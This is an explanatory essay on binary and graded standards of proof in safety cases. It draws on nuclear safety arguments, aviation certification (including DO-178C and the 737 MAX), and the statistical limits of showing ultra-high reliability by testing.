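# Graded and Binary Standards of Proof in Safety Cases

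## What a safety case is, and what in it can be binary or graded

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one for a nuclear reactor, an oil platform or a military aircraft, and independent reviewers, often including a regulator, examine it before the system goes into service. The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a single definition for everything it runs, from warplanes to hospitals, and it requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". One of the ministry's engineers adds, in the mailing-list thread *Two Process-Industry Accidents*, that the meaning of this in practice varies greatly.

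The standard of proof, meaning how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone accepts it, can be binary or graded. On a binary standard, a claim, a step or a whole case either passes or fails. On a graded standard, support comes in degrees, and the degree required may rise with what is at stake. The choice affects the effort and expense of assessment. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) cites the computer-based protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and the delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

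### Origins

Safety cases developed in the British nuclear industry. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and to 1965 legislation that made them compulsory. Operators still hold site licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and a licence condition requires them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The early cases were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor type whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on its safety case found no good way to fit a computer into such a narrative. Their solution was the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

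Other industries adopted the idea through law reform and in response to disaster. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open, and that controls should be proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. British law retains the last proposal as the duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK then fell by more than 75% within a decade, though other changes after the disaster may account for some or all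 of the fall.

By 1998, explicit safety cases were also required for military systems and railways. Civil aviation has largely kept to guidelines that list the evidence a developer must produce but don't state the argument. Since 2011, its software guideline, DO-178C, has mentioned an assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed the practice of British safety-critical industries to see what hospitals might learn from it.

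Some safety cases have failed. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, listed the outsourcing of the aircraft's safety case in 2004–05, which produced a large amount of paper, as part of the background to the accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, drew a general lesson from his inquiry and told inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) that a detailed claim structure can give "an illusion of proficiency and rigour" if nobody challenges it. ONR replaced that guide in June 2026, after a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister had called for a reset of safety cases. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to make them practical documents again, which operators use to run a plant safely.

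### Claims, argument and evidence in a small example

One example is the safety case for a computer-based system that must shut down a reactor on demand. When the core temperature passes a set limit, the system opens the circuit breakers that feed the magnets holding up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and the reaction stops. The top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In other words, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴.

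The engineers have identified three hazards. The software may make a wrong decision, failing to signal a shutdown when it reads a dangerous temperature. The program may halt on an error such as a division by zero, or the breakers may stick after the shutdown signal is sent. For each hazard the case has a subclaim, a statement offered in support of the claim above it. The subclaims are that wrong decisions and stuck breakers each occur on fewer than one demand in 20,000, and that halts cannot occur. Tests support the limits on wrong decisions and stuck breakers. Static analysis, which checks the program text automatically without running it, supports the subclaim about halts.

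The argument from the subclaims to the top claim is an addition:

1/20,000 + 0 + 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

Adding the three hazards' chances gives a valid upper limit even if the hazards tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. But the limit may be too low if there is a fourth way to miss a demand. The case therefore needs a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the claim above them. Here the side-claim is that the three hazards are the only ones. The evidence for it is a hazard review, in which engineers systematically search the design for ways it could fail.

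Two notations for drawing such an argument are in common use. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is the work of Adelard, a London safety consultancy. Their vocabularies map onto each other closely:

| Part of the shutdown case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 | Goal | Claim |
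| Add up the limits for the hazards | Strategy | Argument |
| Limits on wrong decisions, halts and stuck breakers | Sub-goals | Subclaims |
| There are no other hazards | Assumption, or a further goal | Side-claim |
| Test records, static analysis report, hazard review | Solutions | Evidence |

CAE and GSN diagrams differ in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows. According to Rushby, users of CAE also tend to write out at length why a step holds, while users of GSN rely more on the structure of the diagram and often join a goal to its sub-goals with no strategy in between. He criticises both notations for leaving parts of their meaning undefined. An arrow between two boxes may mean that the lower statements guarantee the upper one, or only that they favour it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recall in *Assurance 2.0* that in some early readings the arrow only showed how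 the case divided into parts. Drawing the diagram therefore does not determine the standard of proof. ONR does not prescribe any notation.

### Where the question arises

The shutdown case requires a choice between binary and graded standards in six places: the wording of the top claim, each reasoning step, the weight of each piece of evidence, the status of each doubt, belief in the case as a whole, and the decision.

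A top claim can be absolute or quantitative. "The system never misses a demand" rules out any failure, whereas "fewer than one in 10,000" allows failures but limits their rate. One case can contain both kinds of claim. In the specimen GSN diagram that Rushby reproduces, the claim for one hazard is that the designers have eliminated it, and the claims for two others are that they occur with a probability below 10⁻⁶ and below 10⁻³ per year. The truth of a claim that risk is ALARP also depends on what further precautions would cost. All of these claims are still either true or false. The top claim of the shutdown case is false if the pfd is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, even though that is only slightly above the limit.

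A reasoning step is deductive if the claim must be true whenever the subclaims and side-claim are true, as in the addition above. It is inductive if they make the claim likely but don't guarantee it. The addition would become inductive without the side-claim about other hazards. From the start, Bishop and Bloomfield's method allowed a mixture of deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules to reach a true-or-false result, probabilistic arguments, which produce a number, and qualitative arguments, such as an appeal to the staff's skill or to compliance with a quality standard.

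Evidence is graded almost by nature. A test campaign of 50,000 simulated demands supports the limit on wrong decisions better than one of 5,000, and a hazard review by an independent team counts for more than one by the designers alone. An assessor can still set a pass mark and treat a claim with enough evidence as settled in the rest of the argument. The pass mark may depend on the stakes. ONR expects the quality of evidence to be in proportion to the size of the potential risk and the complexity of the case.

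A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. Suppose a reviewer of the shutdown case notices that the simulated temperatures rise more smoothly than real ones do. This is an undercutting defeater, because it casts doubt on the support for the claim about wrong decisions. A log of an actual missed shutdown could be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim false. A strict reviewer would keep the case open until the engineers had removed the doubt about the simulation. A more lenient reviewer might let them estimate the risk it poses and, if that risk is small, knowingly accept the doubt as residual.

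Belief in the whole case may be expressed as a verdict that the argument is sound, a phrase such as "high confidence", or a probability. The decision that follows is binary, since the reactor either starts or stays shut down, much as a court must convict or acquit. But what is approved can be limited by conditions, time or scope. Bishop and Bloomfield describe conditional acceptance, in which a system enters service while its operators monitor named "areas of concern", and some nuclear safety cases are valid only for a short period or a temporary modification.

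Choosing a binary or graded standard for one part of a safety case does not force the same choice for the others. The engineers on the shutdown system could state a quantitative top claim, reach it by a deductive step, weigh the test evidence by degrees, require a full answer to every doubt, and end with a yes-or-no decision. ONR's current guide, *Safety cases*, which took effect in 2026, combines both standards when it describes claims as assertions "shown to be verifiably true with appropriate confidence". Truth is all-or-nothing, but how much confidence is appropriate depends on the case. An argument over whether safety cases "should be probabilistic" is therefore hard to follow until the parties say which part of the case they mean.

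### A probability in the claim and a probability of the claim

Two different probabilities can attach to the same claim, and they are easy to confuse. The top claim of the shutdown case contains the probability 10⁻⁴, which describes how the system behaves. If an assessor is 95% sure that the claim is true, the 95% describes the assessor's belief. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a claim to contain a probability, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), but treats confidence in the case as something assessors judge externally. Either kind of probability can occur without the other. An assessor may be only 99% sure that "the program cannot halt", a claim that contains no probability, and a regulator may accept the claim about the pfd without stating how confident it is.

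The internal number expresses aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world itself. Nobody can predict on which demand the breakers will stick. Software does not wear out or stick, but the temperatures it receives as input vary from one demand to the next, and some rare sequence may expose a fault. The external number expresses epistemic uncertainty, which here is the assessor's uncertainty about the system's actual pfd. Further testing can reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory, since a system is no more reliable after 50,000 successful tests than before them unless someone has changed it.

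The two numbers can be combined, but they cannot stand in for each other. Write q for the actual pfd, and suppose the assessor believes with probability 0.95 that q is below 10⁻⁴. If the claim is false, q could in principle be as high as 1. The assessor's probability that the next demand fails is then bounded only by

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty, some 500 times worse than the figure in the claim. If the assessor is also certain that q is at most 10⁻³ even when the claim is false, the bound drops to 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻³, which is 1.45 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly everything turns on what the assessor believes about the 5% of possibilities in which the claim fails, and neither headline number contains that information.

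### The two leading positions

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a safety case should first be a sound argument, and that probabilities come second. The assessor weighs each piece of evidence against a threshold, and every step above the evidence should be deductive, so that the top claim follows from the accepted facts. This is mainly because people look for information that confirms what they already believe, and an inductive step gives a reviewer no clear test of when it is good enough, which tempts safety case authors to add extra support "just in case". A deductive step gives the reviewer a definite question to answer, and a gap in the reasoning shows up as a missing side-claim. Their method, Assurance 2.0, also requires support to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Probabilities for the whole case are then used chiefly to help decide how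 much effort a given risk deserves, though Bloomfield and Rushby call the available ways of assessing them fairly weak. In 2015 Rushby described the insistence on deductive steps as a radical proposal and said its feasibility in practice was still an open question.

The rival position is that support comes in degrees throughout the argument. The engineers who developed structured safety cases regarded their arguments as inductive because they knew that nobody can test every path through even moderately complex software. Some assessors go further and build a Bayesian belief network, a model of how claims and findings depend on one another, to calculate the probability of the top claim from the probabilities of the evidence. Rushby objects that credible probabilities are very hard to obtain for many kinds of evidence, and that the calculation ignores the reasons given in the argument. But a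 threshold also has a drawback, because an assessor who treats a claim as settled stops counting the remaining doubt. If the three subclaims and the side-claim of the shutdown case each pass at 95% confidence, and the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

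## How aviation sets failure rates but certifies software pass or fail

Civil aviation applies graded and binary standards to the same aircraft. For parts that break at random, regulators limit how often a dangerous failure may happen, and the limit gets stricter as the consequences get worse. They set no such limit for software, but its developer must meet every objective on a list. Only the length of the list depends on how much harm a malfunction could do.

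### From severity to a permitted rate

The basic US requirement for aircraft systems takes up less than a page of the airworthiness regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one accepted way of meeting it in an advisory circular, and manufacturers may propose others. The circular's current edition, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses the same severity classes and probability terms as the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

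The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, such as braking or displaying airspeed, engineers work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They place each "failure condition" in one of five classes, and the class sets its highest acceptable average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
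|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people other than the flight crew seriously or fatally injured | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress and possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

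The FAA allows a little leeway in these limits because data on component failures are seldom precise. It asks for a probability "on the order of" the limit, and may accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

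10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

All three inputs were rough, but the FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed using it and the qualitative rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

The regulation doesn't contain the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It requires a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. For a large fleet, this definition can be stricter than the number. By Rushby's count, the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2015, which at two hours each would come to over 10⁸ hours. Over that time, a single condition exactly at the 10⁻⁹ limit would have had about a one in ten chance of occurring. If a hundred conditions were at the limit, one would expect around ten catastrophes. Real conditions may be far below their limits, but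 the example shows why the FAA refuses to treat 10⁻⁹ as sufficient. An applicant who calculates a low enough probability still fails if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Once the engineers have a limit for the whole condition, they divide it among components. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a main valve and its backup both fail, and the backup can fail without anyone noticing. One way to satisfy the FAA is to check the backup often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks stays below 1/1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. The main valve may then fail at most once in a million hours, since 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. If the main valve instead failed once in 100,000 hours, the backup would need a check every 10 hours. Larger systems need a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of failures that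 lead to the condition, but the principle is the same.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Hydraulic fluid leaking onto both valves, or the same maintenance error on each, would make the product meaningless. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it forbids single failures from causing a catastrophe, however rare they are. A part expected to fail once in 10¹² hours would have a failure rate a thousand times below the numerical limit, but it would still break this rule if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. The only exception is for a failure that the applicant can show, without using a probability, to be so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss it. The binary rule protects against errors in the calculation, especially wrongly assuming independence.

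### The 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

The applicant chooses a severity class before any calculation, and the choice can depend on what the pilots are expected to do. A fault that would destroy the aircraft if ignored may count as less severe if the crew can recognise and correct it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may assume that the crew responds correctly. The analysis therefore includes a yes-or-no judgment about the pilots' response, although real crews respond correctly only some of the time.

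Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much can depend on that judgment. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. Boeing classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would notice the movement and counteract it with the trim controls or switch off the motor that moved the tail. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

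In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption. Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator, but without reproducing the faulty sensor that would cause it. The pilots so tested did not face the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same fault set off in the accidents.

The assumption that crews would respond correctly and in time was demanding. Suppose the fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the highest rate allowed for a major condition, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew responds wrongly or too late. To keep such crashes to 10⁻⁹ per hour, crews may fail at most once in 10,000 attempts. If they fail once in 100, the crash rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. No simulator programme of ordinary size could distinguish these two failure rates with any confidence. If the condition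 had been classed as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded dependence on one sensor, with no need to estimate the sensor's reliability.

Congress responded in 2020 with an aircraft certification law that requires manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times to them, and the FAA implemented this requirement in a 2024 circular. The FAA now asks applicants to verify that pilots will recognise each indication, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. Once applicants have made these checks, they may still count the response as accomplished, so the judgment remains binary but requires more evidence.

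### Where the numbers stop

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of the kind engineers enter in a fault tree. The FAA calls a programming mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but isn't one itself. Testing every possible state can expose such errors in simple systems, but is impossible in complex ones. No practical amount of testing could directly demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour either. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", meaning planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

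The accepted guideline for software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Its five software levels correspond to the severity classes, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Engineers often call them Design Assurance Levels (DALs). LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* outlines how engineers derive the level from the hazard assessment and pass it down from the aircraft function to the hardware and software that perform it.

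Each level has its own list of objectives. The developer must also meet some of them "with independence", which means that someone other than the person who did the work has to verify it. Rushby counts the objectives as follows, for DO-178C and for its predecessor of 1993:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
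| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 5 |

Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, gives the same counts for DO-178C. Its table also has a column headed "failure rate", with 10⁻⁹ beside Level A and 10⁻⁷ beside Level B. Those figures limit how often the failure condition may occur in the aircraft, so completing the 71 objectives for Level A does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

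A developer either meets an objective or does not. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy all of the objectives for the assigned level, so meeting 70 out of 71 is not enough. A reviewer may still need judgment to decide whether an objective is met, for example when checking that a requirement is unambiguous.

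The objectives for test coverage show how the grading works. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, such as each of the two conditions in "if the landing gear is down and the speed is low". The one other objective specific to Level A requires developers to verify any machine code they can't trace back to the source program.

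The permitted rate of the failure condition falls a hundredfold from hazardous to catastrophic, while DO-178C's list of software objectives grows from 69 to 71 and the number that need independence rises from 21 to 33. Both scales follow severity, but no calculation converts one into the other. DO-178C gives no estimate of how much the extra work at Level A improves software reliability.

### What is lost between levels

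The shorter lists raise a question about the unstated argument that the objectives support. If it takes the full Level A list to establish that software is correct, it is hard to see how 26 objectives can establish it at Level D. If 26 are enough, the other 45 seem unnecessary.

Rushby reconstructed the argument behind one small part of the guideline, the seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements. These requirements are the first full statement of what the software must do, and the review should show that they correctly represent what the wider system needs from it. Two of the objectives address this directly. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, so that nothing is missing or wrong, and must be traceable to them, so that nothing has been added without a reason. The reconstruction exposed an ambiguity in the traceability objective, whose title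 suggests tracing in one direction and whose text suggests the other. Rushby treats the remaining five objectives as ways of raising confidence in the review. For instance, requirements that are precise, verifiable and written to a standard are easier to compare with the system requirements.

On this reading, the shorter list of objectives at Level D makes some sense. DO-178C keeps the objectives on compliance and traceability and the one on accuracy and consistency, and drops the other four. The developer still has to support every part of the conclusion, but with fewer safeguards against a careless review. But one fragment is not enough to show that this reading holds for the whole guideline, and DO-178C does not label its objectives as essential or supplementary.

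Rushby compares three ways of weakening an argument for a less critical system. He rejects leaving out a necessary subclaim, because the conclusion no longer follows from what remains. He accepts asking for less evidence for each subclaim, which lowers the threshold for treating it as settled but keeps the reasoning intact. He also accepts restructuring the argument. DO-178C seems to do this between Levels C and D, where it removes a layer of detailed design requirements and the argument passes directly from the high-level requirements to the program.

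Rushby recommends that developers who reduce evidence do so evenly across subclaims. If the evidence supports each of ten independent subclaims with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.90. Lowering every subclaim to 0.95 reduces that probability to about 0.60, while lowering just one to 0.50 reduces it to about 0.46. Rushby acknowledges that this calculation treats all subclaims alike, although some matter more than others. He leaves it to future research to determine how to allow for this, and whether developers can derive a restructured argument from the full one in a way that guarantees its soundness. Until that research succeeds, the difference between two levels is a matter of professional consensus.

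### Replacing the list with an argument

A fixed list also causes trouble when a developer wants to use a method that isn't on it. DO-178B already allowed alternative methods if the applicant explained why they met the safety objectives. But it contained no such explanation for its own methods, so applicants had no example to compare theirs with.

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to solve this by stating what the whole list is for. An international working group created them, and Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021), in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, applied them in an industrial case study while NASA, the FAA and companies were evaluating them. There are three, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for newcomers:

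- Intent: the defined behaviour of the system is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want from it.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

An applicant would argue that the product has all three properties and choose evidence to support that argument. Each property is binary, like an objective in DO-178C, but the applicant would have three conclusions to defend and no agreed set of steps for defending them. MCAS would have raised questions under the intent property, because its defined behaviour on a false sensor reading was not what anyone wanted.

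Adoption has been slow. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway (2025) still had to correct five misconceptions, including the belief that the properties introduce fundamentally new concepts. They see the main use in emerging technologies that have no settled route to approval. Adjusting the requirements to the level of criticality is also harder with the properties. A regulator can shorten a list of requirements for less critical software, but it is less clear how to require less of an argument.

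European air traffic management already uses explicit safety arguments. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, which the UK retained after leaving the Union, a provider of air traffic services that changes its equipment or procedures must show that the change meets its safety criteria "with sufficient confidence, via a complete, documented and valid argument". This sets a binary standard for the argument but a graded one for confidence. Aircraft certification may differ partly because a common list of requirements is better suited to thousands of aircraft built to one approved design than to a control centre with its own airspace, traffic, staff and procedures.

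The freedom to write a custom-made safety case comes with less scrutiny. Many specialists worked on DO-178C over more than five years, while perhaps only the developer and the regulator will read the argument for a particular product. This was Rushby's largest concern about custom-made cases, and a fair one after the Nimrod safety case. As a compromise, he proposed that the industry rewrite guidelines such as DO-178C as template arguments, which developers would adapt to their products.

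### How much the safety record proves

Defenders of the existing method usually argue that it works. In 2015, Rushby called modern airliners extraordinarily safe and said that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software. The committee that revised DO-178B seems to have taken a similar view. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee wanted to modernise the guideline "without raising the bar", because the old version balanced effort and confidence appropriately.

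Rushby himself states a large exception to the claim about software. Some incidents came from faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, and he sets these aside because DO-178C only covers whether software meets the requirements it is given. The later 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people, belong to this category because MCAS did what its requirements specified. They therefore count against the certification process as a whole, even if they don't count against DO-178C.

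We also cannot tell from the record what Level A's 45 additional objectives achieve, because no airline has flown a fleet with Level D software instead. Redundant systems, trained crews and the rule against single failures may each also prevent a software error from becoming an accident. Rushby concedes that although present practices are effective, "we do not really know why they are effective".

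Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offers a statistical explanation that does not depend on proving 10⁻⁹. Let p be the probability that a system has no critical faults when it enters service, and f the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The probability that it survives n flights is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the total never falls below p. If certification makes p at least 0.9, each type has at least a 90% chance of never having such a failure, however long it flies. If any fault is assumed to lead to failure, reaching 10⁻⁹ by assurance alone would require p to be 0.999999999, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

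A 90% chance of having no critical fault is not enough by itself, since about one in ten aircraft types would still be expected to have one. Flight experience has to provide the remaining confidence. The mathematics that Rushby cites gives useful predictions as long as the flights already completed without failure are more than about a tenth of the total the prediction covers. A thousand test flights without failure would then support confidence in roughly the first 10,000 flights, and those, if also free of failure, would support confidence in the next stage with a larger fleet. If a fault appears, investigators look for the cause and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after battery problems. A model by Bishop suggests that finding and repairing faults in this way improves long-run safety considerably, even when repairs are imperfect.

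This is a plausible account of how a fleet can become safer than anyone could prove at approval. The model assumes, but does not show, that DO-178C makes p as high as 0.9, and it attributes much of the fleet's safety to what happens after certification. It also depends on the first failures being survivable or on a quick response to them. With the 737 MAX, the first failure that publicly revealed the problem killed 189 people, and the fleet kept flying until the second accident more than four months later.

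Even if the safety record did vindicate the method, it would do so mainly for aircraft like those that produced the record. Rushby notes that closer integration with ground systems, greater autonomy and adaptive software are changing what the guidelines must cover, and for such systems the decades of safe flight are weaker evidence for the method.

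## What testing can show about failure rates

Testing can show that a failure rate is moderately low, but not that it is as low as the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that aviation allows for a catastrophic condition. To justify such a figure before a system enters service, an assessor needs other grounds for confidence, and the conclusion depends heavily on how good those grounds are.

### Testing with nothing else to go on

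Suppose that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that its failure rate λ is constant but unknown. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, model an assessor with no other information by giving every possible rate equal weight before the test. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so the test shifts weight towards the lower rates. Averaging over the new weights gives the probability that the system runs for a further t hours without failing:

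t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure the assessor should assign a 50% chance to surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a one in a thousand chance to surviving another million. To reach even a 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to test for 10⁹ hours, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Littlewood and Strigini concede that people can quibble with equal weighting, which is only one way to represent ignorance, but no reasonable alternative closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

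Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion by classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the wait to 114 years.

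Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six versions of a program. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the ten-hour requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair may also introduce a new and possibly worse fault.

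Testing is much more likely to demonstrate that a protective system meets a modest target, especially if engineers can simulate demands faster than real ones occur. The shutdown system's software, for example, may make a wrong decision on at most one demand in 20,000. Software exactly at that limit would pass 50,000 independent tests with probability (1 − 1/20,000)^50,000, or about 8%, so passing them all supports the limit with 92% confidence. After only 5,000 tests without a failure, the confidence would be 22%. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

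Self-driving cars are harder to test because the target failure rate is low and the demands come from ordinary traffic. American roads have about one death per hundred million miles driven. Strigini (2021) reports a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they match this rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars in service could cover the distance in under seven weeks, but the public would be exposed during that time to the risk that the test was meant to assess.

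The 95% is a classical confidence level, meaning that cars exactly at the limit would have had a 95% chance of at least one fatal crash during the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the rate is below the limit, given the test results and what the assessor believed beforehand. People base decisions on both kinds of "95% confidence", although they mean very different things.

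### What prior belief adds

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing begins. They may know that it is simple, that experienced engineers built it and that other engineers have checked it thoroughly. Such evidence is hard to convert into a failure rate, but it may justify a probability p that the system has no critical faults.

Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with test results. Assume that a faulty system fails on each demand with probability q, independently of other demands. Before any tests, Rushby's formula for aircraft gives the system's probability of surviving r demands:

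p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r

The probability of surviving n demands has the same form. If n counts all demands, including the first r, a system that survives n must also have survived r. The chance of reaching n, given that the system has already passed r, is therefore the ratio

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor still doesn't know q. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, here the value of p, and assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that no spread of belief over different values of q gives a lower result than the worst single value, so the assessor can find that value and use it.

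Suppose that p is 0.9, the system has passed 1,000 demands, and the question is whether it will reach 10,000.

| Failure probability if faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty system passes the first 1,000 | Chance of reaching 10,000, given that the system passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99.1% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 94.6% |
| 0.00026 | 77% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 96.1% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.01% | over 99.9% |

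A system with a high q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low q will probably survive the remaining demands, so the worst case lies in between. To find it for n = 10r, let s = (1 − q)^r, the chance that a faulty system passes the tests. With p = 0.9, the ratio becomes (9 + s¹⁰)/(9 + s). Its derivative is zero when s⁹(10 + s) = 1, so s is about 0.768 and q is about 0.26/r. The minimum ratio is 0.929. For 10r further demands, rather than 10r in total, the minimum is 0.927.

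The same calculation for other priors shows how much of the result comes from p:

| Prior belief in fault-freeness (p) | Worst-case chance of surviving another r demands | Worst-case chance of reaching 10r in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Testing helps most over a future period about as long as the test itself. Over a period ten times as long, it raises a prior of 90% by only three percentage points, and over still longer periods the result falls back towards the prior. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise the method by saying that n hours without failure make another 10 × n likely, but they start from 95% confidence that there are no critical faults.

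With p = 0, the ratio reduces to (1 − q)^(n − r), which approaches zero as q approaches 1. A system with such a high q would have been very unlikely to pass the tests. But if the assessor puts all belief on a single value of q and none on fault-freeness, passing the tests cannot change that belief, so even a million tests provide no worst-case assurance. The 50% rule avoids this outcome only by assuming a particular spread of belief over failure rates.

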